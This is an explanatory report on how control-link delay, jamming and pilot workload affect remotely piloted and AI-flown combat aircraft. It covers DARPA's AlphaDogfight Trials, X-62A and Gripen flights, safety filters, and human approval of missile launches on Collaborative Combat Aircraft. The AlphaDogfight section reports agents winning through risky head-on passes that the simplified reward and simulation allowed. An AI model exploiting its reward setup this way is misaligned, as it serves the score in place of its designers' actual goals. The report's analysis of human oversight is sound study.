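A score of 0.539 does not mean a 54 per cent chance of winning. The simulated aircraft was deliberately made much better than its opponent, with pilots pulling up to 11 times the force of gravity while the enemy never exceeded 7.3. This advantage kept the average score above zero even at a delay of 1.25 seconds. Thirtyacre therefore asks readers to consider how far the score fell and ignore the score itself. He reasons that if two equal aircraft would score about zero, a drop of 0.406 would put the delayed pilot in a highly defensive position that he would probably not survive.

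Even after that subtraction, the results may overstate how well pilots with long delays would fight. Thirtyacre noticed that these pilots used their better aircraft to escape from bad positions, which they couldn't have done in an equal aircraft. The enemy software was also predictable at times, and a human opponent might have taken more advantage of their mistakes.

The way Thirtyacre applied the delay also made the task easier for the pilots than a real link would. They saw the enemy's current position, without the first of the three delays. Over a real link, a pilot whose commands take a second to show their effect would also see the enemy half a second late. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested video and command delays separately. Slower video made the machine stray further, and slowing the commands as well, to about 0.08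 to 0.11 seconds one-way, made it even less stable. The delay in Thirtyacre's simulator was also constant, whereas a real one can vary, and people adapt much less well to variable delay.

Training could narrow the gap. The pilots had only ten minutes' practice, and one averaged 0.668 in an engagement with 1.25 seconds of delay, better than the typical pilot did with no delay. Pilots used to aircraft that need only small stick movements seemed to do better, though Thirtyacre did not record this systematically.

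Adding weapons could change the results in either direction. Some modern missiles can hit a target far to the side of the aircraft's nose, so a pilot might not need the position the score rewards. With such missiles, both aircraft in a two-circle fight would pass through each other's line of fire, and Thirtyacre suspects that staying close in a single circle might be safer. He also expects classic dogfights to be rare. The experiment is good evidence that delay makes close manoeuvring worse, but it did not test a remote pilot who leaves the manoeuvring to the aircraft and decides only when to fire.

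### Hiding the delay or shortening it

A predictive display compensates for the delay by using the pilot's commands and the link's delay to calculate what the aircraft will be doing when the commands arrive. Thirtyacre suggests a marker showing where the lift vector would end up if the pilot stopped rolling now. This would help with the most common error in his experiment. But it needs a steady, known delay, and it can predict only the pilot's own aircraft. It cannot predict the enemy's next turn, so the possible error of 310 metres remains. Such displays have shown promise with slow vehicles in still surroundings, but Thirtyacre found no one who had applied them to anything like a dogfight.

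He would also let the aircraft manage its own speed, and perhaps finish the attack by itself once the pilot has it in a good position. If the enemy then jammed its sensors, the pilot would have to take over again mid-fight. The drivers in the previous section needed several seconds to take over a car well.

Satellites in low orbit shorten the signal's path. TU Berlin's *Non-Terrestrial Networks* gives their one-way delay as 5 to 20 milliseconds. In December 2022, GA-ASI, the Reaper's manufacturer, flew one controlled through such satellites. The company's *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* (2023) claims significantly lower latency and says that the link works in all phases of flight, but gives no measurements. In Defense Advancement's *MQ-9 Reaper Drone Tested with Upgraded SATCOM*, the manager of a test programme for the Reaper's satellite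 upgrade put the reduction in latency at a factor of ten.

If that factor covers the whole link, one-way delays of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds shrink to between 0.025 and 0.1, and the round trip falls below the 0.25 seconds that Thirtyacre's pilots barely noticed. If it covers only the satellite hop, a link that took 1.0 seconds one-way still takes about 0.78, because the encryption, video processing and ground networks are as slow as before. The round trip would then be nearly 1.6 seconds, long enough for the pilots in the trial run to lose control. Each low-orbit satellite also passes over in 5 to 15 minutes, so the link has to keep switching satellites, and any change in delay at the switch would disrupt a predictive display.

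The oldest remedy for control-link delay is to put the pilot near the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that crews in the Middle East flew the Predator within 25 miles of their base because of what their commander called a six-second satellite delay, and crews in Nevada took over beyond that. For years the Reaper also needed a crew near the runway. Its autopilot can now handle the time-critical work of taking off and landing while a distant crew supervises by satellite. The magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that this cut the ground team for one deployment from about 55 people to 10.

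A remote pilot controlling a dogfight from nearby would have to be within radio line of sight, where the enemy can reach him. One Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week to a Russian unit that hunts them, according to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Ukraine's defence minister wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country. That would protect them, but the control link would be longer and could fail in more places.

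### When the link is jammed

A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with a stronger signal, which makes the delay unlimited. The problem is worse near the target, where the drone is far from its pilot and closer to the jammer. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives about 400 times stronger. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds, when a small attack drone needs its final corrections.

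Terminal guidance avoids this problem. The operator picks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks the target and steers towards it. In the June 2025 raid on Russian airfields described earlier, the drones could finish their approach this way after losing contact. The Cipher Brief reported in 2026 that Ukraine's fully autonomous weapons were still rare. Most of Ukraine's systems used autonomy for terminal guidance, navigating through jamming or avoiding collisions, and left the choice of target to people. The article gives no hit rates, so it doesn't show how much terminal guidance helps or how often the software follows the wrong object.

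A person has still approved the target but can no longer change his mind. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 25 metres a second reaches its target in 20 seconds. If a civilian walks up to the vehicle in that time, the operator would need a working link to steer the drone away. Many ordinary missiles also cannot be redirected after launch, and most armed forces accept this because the interval is short and the target is already known.

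Remote control also works better when the machine has little manoeuvring to do. A robot guarding a trench, for example, can still hold it if the control link drops for a few seconds. Ukrainian officials said that armed ground robots, controlled from safe locations, held positions at the front for 45 days in late 2025.

A fighter in a dogfight has no such margin. Even after it locks on, the enemy turns, drops decoys and shoots back, so the aircraft may need dozens of new decisions once the link fails. Without a pilot on board, it has to break off or fly the rest of the fight by itself.

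## Aircraft that fly the fight themselves

An aircraft flown by an onboard computer doesn't have to wait for a satellite signal before it moves its controls. Engineers therefore deal with link delay by splitting a pilot's work into two loops. The fast loop, which runs on the aircraft, covers steering, managing speed and aiming. The slow loop covers what the aircraft should achieve and which limits it must respect. A person can run this loop from far away because a second or two of delay rarely matters there.

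DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, divides the work in much the same way. In its description, quoted in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025), a person may plan the overall strategy, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while the machine handles "details of aircraft maneuver and engagement tactics". Those tactics could include when to fire, so it remains unclear whether the person or the machine releases the weapon.

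### How an AI pilot works

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI pilot that Lockheed Martin built for a simulated F-16. Fifty times a second, a neural network takes in data that include the altitude, speed and tilt of both aircraft, the positions of its own aircraft's controls, the distance and direction to the opponent, and the change in many of these values over the last fifth of a second. The network outputs four numbers, which set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle.

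Lockheed trained three networks of this kind. One maneuvers to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two shoot from any direction, but one favors close, damaging shots and the other takes fewer risks. A fourth network selects ten times a second which of the three flies the aircraft.

Reinforcement learning trains such networks by trial and error. The software flies a simulated fight, receives points for good results, and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more points become more likely. The simulation gave points only for damaging the opponent, which an untrained network almost never does, so Pope and colleagues added smaller rewards and penalties along the way. The software gained points for closing in from behind and lost them for flying too low or letting the opponent aim at it. The two shooting networks also paid a penalty for pointing the nose away from the opponent:

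penalty = (angle off target ÷ 180)^(4/9), with the angle in degrees

This curve is steepest near zero. Improving the aim from 90 degrees off to 80 reduces the penalty by about 0.04, while going from 10 degrees to zero reduces it by about 0.28. The penalty therefore strongly favors precise aim.

Lockheed first trained the software against easy opponents that followed a script. Once the software won more than half of these fights, Lockheed added tougher opponents, including earlier versions of the same software, and matched it most often with those that were hard for it to beat. Training a single network to fly the aircraft took up to a month.

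A change of hardware could alter the results. When Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on two types of graphics chip, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. Over thousands of steps, the differences grew until some wins became losses. Rounding the numbers fixed the problem, but the episode shows why engineers have to test such software on the hardware that will run it in flight.

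### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before paying for flights in real aircraft, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) give the organisers' account in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulation, and eight teams entered software. In the final event, in August 2020, the teams fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the top four played a knockout on the third. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4.

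Heron's software then fought five engagements against an F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. Each fight started with neither side at an advantage. The software won 5–0, mostly with quick kills at the merge, the moment when two approaching aircraft pass each other. In the last fight Banger survived the first passes by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the turn, but still lost. Lockheed's agent also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues.

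The simulated gun was simpler than a real one. It had no trigger and fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its nose pointed within about one degree of an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 910 metres), at a rate that depended on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

A second of good aim at 1,000 feet did twice as much damage as a second at 2,000 feet, so an agent that kept flying straight at its opponent scored more and more until the last moment.

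### Where the advantage came from

The software had better data than any pilot gets in combat. It received the opponent's exact position, speed and tilt, and DeMay and colleagues themselves call this "perfect state information" unrealistic. Banger's virtual-reality headset displayed similar information, with an icon to point him towards an opponent he couldn't see, but he had to look at and interpret it. GTRI, the research institute that entered one of the losing teams, points out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

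The software also took risks that a person would avoid. GTRI says that Heron's agent won by facing its opponents and shooting head-on, a difficult tactic that fighter pilots don't typically use. If two aircraft close at 500 metres a second, they cross the whole range of the simulated gun in about 1.5 seconds. An agent that keeps aiming until the range is 500 feet has 0.3 seconds left before a collision, and a person needs more than 0.2 seconds just to react to something on a screen. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) described the fights between AI agents as "playing chicken". After a collision in a simulator, the software can start another fight.

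The final between Heron and Lockheed is the best evidence of how much this mattered. Both agents had the same noiseless data and a simulation that updated 50 times a second, so neither better data nor slow human reactions can explain Heron's 16–4 win. Pope and colleagues report that their Lockheed agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's but from farther away, and that it seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass. In a head-on pass at constant speed, breaking off at 800 feet instead of 500 gives up nearly a quarter of the possible damage, even though it shortens the attack by less than 0.2 seconds. Heron's agent often finished these fights with little health left, so a pilot would be unlikely to consider its tactics safe.

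Pope and colleagues suspect that their training caused the caution. They had made the simulated aircraft ten times tougher so that the software could practise shooting for longer, and it learned to plan for a longer fight than the real contest allowed. Designers' choices therefore partly determine how much risk an AI pilot takes, sometimes unintentionally.

Precision probably mattered too, because a computer that corrects its aim 50 times a second is well suited to holding the nose within one degree of a target for a second or more while both aircraft move. In the experiments on control-link delay described earlier, pilots often knew where to point the aircraft but stopped the roll too early or too late. Onboard software doesn't have the link delay that caused many of those errors.

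Reaction speed may explain less of the result than people assume. In the same experiments, an extra delay of 0.25 seconds, slightly longer than a simple human reaction, made no clear difference to pilots' scores. If adding that much delay barely hurts a pilot's position, removing it may not help much either. The comparison is rough because the scores measured position and left out shooting, where small delays probably matter more. A cleaner test would rerun the AlphaDogfight matches with software that had to react a quarter of a second late, then with noisy data, and then without head-on shots. The trials did not separate these advantages, so the 5–0 result is good evidence that the software beat a skilled pilot under those rules with all of them combined, but weak evidence about which ones mattered.

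### The X-62A

DARPA (2020) announced that it would next test the algorithms on actual aircraft and measure how much pilots trusted them. This work was part of its Air Combat Evolution programme, and the main aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. A safety pilot sits on board in every test, ready to take over.

The X-62A flew its first AI dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Officials said the AI did well from both attacking and defending positions but wouldn't say who won, according to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*. Copp (2024) reported for AP in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against* that by May 2024 the aircraft had made about two dozen similar flights and some versions of the software were already beating human pilots.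 Neither report lists the results, so outsiders can't tell how often the AI won or against whom.

The May 2024 flight that Kendall rode in is the best described. Copp watched it on condition that she published nothing until it was over. The AI pulled five times the force of gravity at more than 550 miles an hour, and the two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other. Kendall told a conference that the contest was roughly even and that the opposing pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. He thought a less experienced pilot would have lost. The contest was much closer than the 5–0 result, but the software, the aircraft and the opponent were all different.

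Even these fights left out some of what makes combat hard, such as having to find the opponent. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a military test pilot, notes that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested surroundings and adversaries who did not cooperate with the test.

Flying exposed errors that a simulator can't reveal. The X-62A team feeds data from each flight back into the simulator and retrains the software. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told Copp that "it's all guesswork" until you fly.

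### Limits that the software cannot cross

A person on the ground can't stop an aircraft from hitting another one a second from now, but can decide in advance how close it may come. Engineers have built filters that enforce such limits at machine speed. The filter checks each command from the pilot or the AI and, if the command would break a limit, replaces it with the nearest safe one. The usual mathematics, a control barrier function, restricts how fast the aircraft may approach a limit:

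speed towards the limit ≤ k × distance left

If k is 0.2 per second (an illustrative value), an aircraft 2,000 feet above its minimum altitude may descend at up to 400 feet per second, but one 500 feet above it may descend at only 100. The allowed descent rate falls to zero at the minimum altitude. A real filter must also account for how quickly the aircraft can pull up.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a filter of this type in a simulation of the X-62A, with a neural network flying and another aircraft in its path. In September 2024 researchers flew a related filter on the real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because a human was flying, these flights did not test the filter on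 an AI pilot in a dogfight. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested further safety rules that hold autonomous aircraft to limits set by the user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades, aligns human researchers with* (2026).

The split between fast and slow loops is most convincing here. A person chooses the minimum altitude or distance without time pressure, and the delay does not affect how well the aircraft fights.

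### Beyond visual range and with real sensors

Most air combat now starts with missiles fired from far away. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing made three flights over the Baltic Sea in which Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, flew a Gripen E fighter in beyond-visual-range scenarios. On the third flight, Centaur used live sensor data to track its opponent, a crewed Gripen D. The testers switched off communication links in some runs to see whether Centaur could manage alone, and SOFX reported that it did.

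Centaur flew the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire, as Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*, and Breaking Defense report. It did not fire anything itself. Taylor (2025), in *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter*, repeats Helsing's wording that Centaur "issued fire commands", which could suggest that no person was involved. Saab's innovation manager, Marcus Wandt, said the winner varied, according to Ground News' *Saab, Helsing Let Gripen Fighter Fly with AI in Charge* (2025).

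Saab estimated that the agent had flown the equivalent of about 50 years in simulation. If flown without a break, that is some 440,000 hours, at least 140 times the experience of the pilot who fought the X-62A with Kendall on board. The software still didn't win every time. Practice in a simulator helps only as far as the simulator resembles the real fight, and Scukins, Klein and colleagues warn in *BVR Gym* (2024) that small changes in equipment performance can drastically change the outcome of air combat.

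A fraction of a second hardly matters at these distances, so any advantage for the AI must come from better judgment about when to turn, fire or run, or from tracking more data. For the same reason, the Gripen arrangement can keep a human decision with little disadvantage if the pilot already knows whose aircraft the target is.

In November 2026 Saab announced that it had also flown its own agent in a Gripen E, again beyond visual range. According to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*, Saab's head of advanced programmes said that the company trains "decision-making not only on manoeuvres", and it expects operational testing or use within months, though these are a manufacturer's claims about its own product.

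The X-62A has started to use real sensors. In tests that the Test Pilot School ran in April 2026, an AI agent steered it through 27 intercepts of a live T-38 training jet in eight flights, using an infrared sensor that detects an aircraft's heat, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier tests used simulated sensor data because real data is noisy and incomplete. The result removes one of the main objections to those earlier flights, at least for intercepts. An intercept ends when the aircraft reaches a good position, so it is easier than a dogfight against an opponent who is trying to win.

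DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, the successor to Air Combat Evolution, plans to study harder fights that involve several AI agents at once, where each agent sees only part of the situation and conditions drift away from those in training. The Air Force's VENOM project is also modifying ordinary F-16s so that AI can fly them. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported in July that piloted flights and autonomy tests had begun.

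### Deciding whether to shoot

After his flight, Kendall told Copp that he would trust this AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons, though he added that humans would always oversee their use. But the flight tested only how well the AI flew.

The AlphaDogfight agents never decided whether to shoot. The simulation counted damage whenever an aircraft's nose was on target, and the training rewarded pointing it there. The simulation had no airliners, friendly jets or retreating enemies, so the agents had no chance to learn when not to attack. The later flights used real aircraft, but the testers still knew beforehand which one was the opponent. A safety filter can't tell which aircraft are hostile, because it works on quantities that the aircraft can measure, such as altitude and distance, and no sensor directly measures hostility.

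Engineers could add friendly aircraft to the simulation and penalise the software for attacking them. Suppose that destroying an enemy earns one point and destroying a friendly aircraft costs c points. On average, shooting then beats holding fire only if:

probability that the aircraft is an enemy > c ÷ (1 + c)

If c is 9, the software should shoot only when the probability that the target is an enemy is above 90 per cent, and if c is 99, above 99 per cent. A computer can apply this rule in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to choose c, which means deciding how many enemies to let go to spare one friendly pilot. The rule also works only if the probability is accurate when the enemy is jamming the sensors and using decoys, and winning dogfights against a single known opponent is no evidence of that.

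## Pilots who supervise uncrewed aircraft and authorise their weapons

The US Air Force plans to let software fly its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and have a person decide when they shoot. In June 2026 it ordered two designs into production, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 eventually, according to ExecutiveGov. An Air Force colonel said the jets had met their goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A fighter (Breaking Defense, *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). At that price, about $28 million each, the Air Force can send them on missions it considers too dangerous for a pilot.

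The U.S. Air Force promises in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. This rule covers only the CCA programme, and the Pentagon's general policy, described earlier, allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves if senior officials approve them. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* attributes the human fire command to a standard US protocol that forbids autonomous release, but the Pentagon's directive contains no such ban. The Air Force could therefore drop its rule without any change to the directive, although it would normally need a senior review before fielding a CCA that chose its own targets.

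Officials have not always described the human role in the same way. At a briefing around the end of 2022, reported in DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, Major General Scott Jobe expected a human "on the loop", while Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel said that a person would consent to the release of weapons. Consent puts the person in the loop, and the Air Force's 2026 wording matches Kunkel's description.

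### From a broad order to a missile launch

Suppose that an F-22 pilot has one CCA flying ahead of him and that it meets an enemy fighter under the same conditions as in the earlier long-range example. The CCA therefore has 80 seconds between detecting the fighter and coming within missile range of it. With made-up but plausible times, the engagement goes like this:

1. The pilot orders the CCA to patrol an area. He does this minutes before the enemy appears, so it uses none of the 80 seconds.
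2. The CCA plans its route and manoeuvres by itself. The pilot doesn't steer, so no link delay affects the flying.
3. Its sensors detect the enemy fighter, and its software needs 6 seconds to build a reliable track.
4. The CCA sends the track to the F-22 and asks for permission to fire. Over a direct radio link the signal arrives almost at once, but the pilot is busy with his own aircraft and takes 5 seconds to notice.
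5. The pilot spends 15 seconds checking whose aircraft it is and 1 second approving the shot.
6. The approval travels back, and the CCA needs 3 seconds to get into position and launch.

The pilot takes 21 of the total 30 seconds, but he doesn't delay the shot, because the CCA still has to wait 50 seconds for the enemy to come within range.

General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said that CCA tests show the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". That phrase could mean that the pilot approves a particular shot and the aircraft handles the details, which would fit the example. It could also mean that the pilot approves a whole class of targets in advance, which a later section discusses.

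### If the link drops before approval

Under the Air Force's rule, a CCA that gets no answer must not fire. It could keep tracking the enemy, fly closer to the F-22 to restore the link, or leave by a route the pilot chose beforehand. The Air Force stated the rule in its July announcement but did not explain which of these the aircraft would do.

A short interruption may do no harm. If jamming starts 20 seconds after detection and lasts 25 seconds, the pilot can finish his check using the track already on his screen. His approval gets through at 45 seconds and the CCA is ready to fire at 48, well before the enemy comes within range. If the jamming lasts a minute, the CCA fires 3 seconds late, when the aircraft are 1.5 kilometres closer. If the link never returns, the CCA cannot fire, and the enemy may still fire at it.

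The programme's rule and the Pentagon's directive can lead to different outcomes when the link fails. Suppose the pilot has picked the enemy fighter as a target but hasn't yet approved the shot at that point. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a target that an operator selected, and lets the machine decide when to fire, so it could allow the CCA to continue. Under the programme's rule, only a person may release the weapon, so the CCA would have to hold its fire.

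The link can also fail just after the pilot approves, leaving him unsure whether the CCA received his answer. If he assumes that it did, nobody may be shooting at the enemy, and if he sends another aircraft, he may waste a missile. In *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, Penney (2022), a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, recommended that the Air Force plan for lost communications. She also wanted fighter pilots to help design the aircraft's behaviour from the start. Their advice would be useful here because a pilot who has lost contact with a CCA needs to be able to guess what it is doing.

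### The 2026 tests

The Air Force announced three tests in 2026 that cover different parts of this sequence:

| | July | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | YFQ-44A | YFQ-44A | YFQ-42A |
| Who gave the orders | An operator, reportedly on the ground | An F-22 pilot in flight | Unreported |
| Weapon | AIM-120 missile | None; simulated combat tasks | AIM-120 missile |
| Target | Digital | Undisclosed | Digital |

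In July, an uncrewed YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base fired an AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. It was the first such shot by a US aircraft of this kind. According to an Anduril executive quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". New Atlas reports that the operator was on the ground, but the Air Force and Anduril did not say where the operator was.

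New Atlas also credits the aircraft with finding the target, which is doubtful. Anduril described software that took in a track, which suggests that the track came from somewhere else. The target was also digital, so there was nothing in the sky for a sensor to find. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". The missile was presumably following simulated data, but he declined to give details. The test is good evidence that a person's order can travel through the system and launch a missile, but not that the aircraft can find an enemy or tell it from a friend.

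Other countries had already fired at physical target drones. Trevithick reports that in December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired at one, and that an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully engaged one with an AIM-120. Those tests covered more of the missile's functions, though everyone involved still knew beforehand what the target was.

Anduril called the July shot a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike, but it is unclear whether this refers to the operator or the target. If the operator was out of sight of the aircraft, his command probably went through a satellite or another relay, with the delays described earlier. Neither the company nor the Air Force gave a figure for the delay.

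In the October test, an F-22 pilot in the air gave high-level orders and the YFQ-44A's software worked out how to carry them out, including some simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025) reported that another F-22 pilot had directed an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, a year earlier. The new test used one of the aircraft that the Air Force is buying, and F-22 pilots will be the first to direct CCAs from the air (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). But the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the pilot had to approve a simulated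 shot, or how long he took.

The YFQ-42A fired its missile in November at the Navy's China Lake range in California. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* explains that the aircraft carries weapons inside its body, which makes it harder for radar to detect. SlashGear's *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* dates the Air Force's announcement to 30 November. The target was again digital, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*. The programme's rule requires a person to give the fire command, but the reports don't identify who gave it or where that person was.

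The Air Force has demonstrated a missile launch on a person's order and, separately, a fighter pilot directing a CCA. It has not announced a test in which a pilot flying a fighter approves a real missile shot from a CCA. Both designs were due to join the December exercise Emerald Flag, which tests how aircraft share data and would be a natural place to try this.

### Whether the July missile was live

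Reports disagree about whether the missile in the July test was live. Breaking Defense and New Atlas called it live, but an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that it was inert. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) points to yellow and brown bands on the missile in the Air Force's photograph. Yellow marks an explosive warhead and brown marks fuel.

Much of this conflict comes from two meanings of "live". In a live-fire test a weapon leaves the aircraft, which a missile can do with a working rocket motor and no explosive warhead. Test missiles often carry measuring instruments where the warhead would be. The missile could therefore have been live in the sense that it flew, but inert because it couldn't explode.

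The yellow band is the main evidence against this reading, but it is weak because the photograph is too poor to show even which variant of the AIM-120 it was. The spokesperson may also have confused the July shot with earlier flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* reports that the YFQ-44A had carried inert training missiles, which stayed attached to the aircraft. Still, the spokesperson is the only official to have addressed the point directly, so the missile probably had a working motor and no warhead. Whether it had a warhead does not show how well the human supervision worked.

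### How many aircraft one person can supervise

The October pilot directed one CCA, but the Air Force's plans would have pilots directing several. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise before some of them have to wait for attention. Researchers who study robots estimate it from the neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably by itself, and the interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to deal with it:

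fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a CCA can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. The pilot attends to one aircraft while the other six work alone, and returns to each just as its 120 seconds run out.

This is a best case, since it assumes that the aircraft need attention at neat intervals and that the pilot always notices at once. A more realistic version adds the time an aircraft spends waiting, either because the pilot is busy or because he hasn't seen the request:

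fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4. The pilot can now supervise three fewer aircraft, even though the aircraft are as capable as before and he works as quickly with each one.

A pilot who supervises as many aircraft as the simple formula allows is also busy every second, which people can't sustain well. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain tested this in 2007 with 42 Navy personnel, who supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and lost track of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. In the example above, the pilot would be busy 100 per cent of the time with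 seven aircraft and 71 per cent with five. By that standard he should supervise at most four, even before we count any waiting.

The number of missiles in that experiment doesn't carry over to CCAs, because a cruise missile on a long flight needs little supervision and the participants sat at a desk with nothing else to fly. Performance would probably still drop when a supervisor is too busy, and a fighter pilot may reach that point sooner because he also has to fly his own aircraft. If flying it takes half his attention, 20 seconds of work on a CCA takes him 40 seconds, and the simple formula gives four aircraft instead of seven.

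Requests also tend to come in bunches during combat. Suppose that the F-22 pilot in the earlier example has four CCAs, and each detects a different enemy fighter at the same moment. The tracks take 6 seconds and the pilot takes 5 to notice. He then needs 16 seconds for each target, or 64 seconds for all four. The last CCA takes another 3 seconds to launch, so it fires after 78 seconds, with 2 seconds to spare. A fifth CCA would fire 14 seconds late, even though the pilot decided on each target as quickly as before.

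Some published ideas would need a much higher fan-out. In CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, Benjamin Jensen and three military officers imagine two F-35s with four CCAs each, a single fighter with 10 CCAs, and 10 fighters with 100. Under the simple formula, a pilot can supervise 10 aircraft only if each can work alone for nine times as long as the pilot spends on it. If the pilot spends 20 seconds on each aircraft, each must work alone for three minutes, which is a long time in an air battle.

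A pilot could direct more aircraft by giving one order to a whole group. CSIS proposes something similar, with ready-made missions that a pilot can assign quickly as the threat changes. This should work well for orders such as "jam the enemy patrol" or "fall back". It helps less with weapons, because the pilot still has to check each target before he approves a shot. A pilot may therefore be able to direct many more CCAs than he can properly approve shots for.

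### The pilot's workload and the controls in the cockpit

Aircraft designers have long worried about overloading fighter pilots. Penney gives the example of the F-4, a complex fighter from the 1960s. Its engineers feared that one person could not fly the aircraft, manage the radar, read the instruments and fire radar-guided missiles, so they added a second cockpit for someone to run the sensors and weapons. Better displays and computers later let the Air Force return to one pilot in the F-15.

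CCAs give the pilot an extra job of the kind the F-4's second crew member did. The F-22 has only one seat, so unless the software takes over enough of the work, the pilot does two jobs at once. CSIS warns that CCAs that can't respond to changes by themselves would give an already overwhelmed pilot more information than a person can process, especially under physical stress and fear.

Some experimental evidence supports leaving the flying to software. In 2005 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang had 36 licensed pilots operate one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and watching for system failures. An autopilot improved both their navigation and their search for targets. A fighter pilot who no longer has to steer his CCAs should benefit in the same way, though the pilots in the experiment were not also flying their own aircraft or experiencing several times the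 force of gravity.

The controls affect how long each interaction takes. At the briefing in about 2022, officials were still exploring the options, but said that pilots probably wouldn't get a second stick and throttle and could use something like a tablet or buttons. Kunkel imagined a pilot looking at a group of possible targets and telling the CCA "live, live, die". A pilot who already knows which aircraft is which can give this command very quickly, but checking the targets beforehand takes most of the time.

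The F-22 pilot in the 2025 MQ-20 test used a tablet to command the drone, according to AviationNews.eu's *F-22 Pilot Commands MQ-20 Avenger Drone In-Flight*. A tablet is easy to add to an old cockpit, but a pilot has to look away from his own displays to use it. He may also have to compare two pictures of the same fight and match the dots on one to the dots on the other. Penney recommends building the CCA controls into the fighter's own software and having the CCA and the pilot share the same picture of the battle. This would shorten the longest step in the sequence, the 15 seconds of checking.

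Trust affects the workload too. Penney found that many pilots in 2022 were sceptical of CCAs, and one said that the technology was not much further along than PowerPoint. The 2026 flights have made that remark out of date, but her broader point about trust still holds. A pilot who can't predict what a CCA will do has to check it more often, which lowers the fan-out. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the software, and pilots may have to learn how each version behaves. A pilot who trusts the aircraft too much saves time, but he may approve a shot without checking it.

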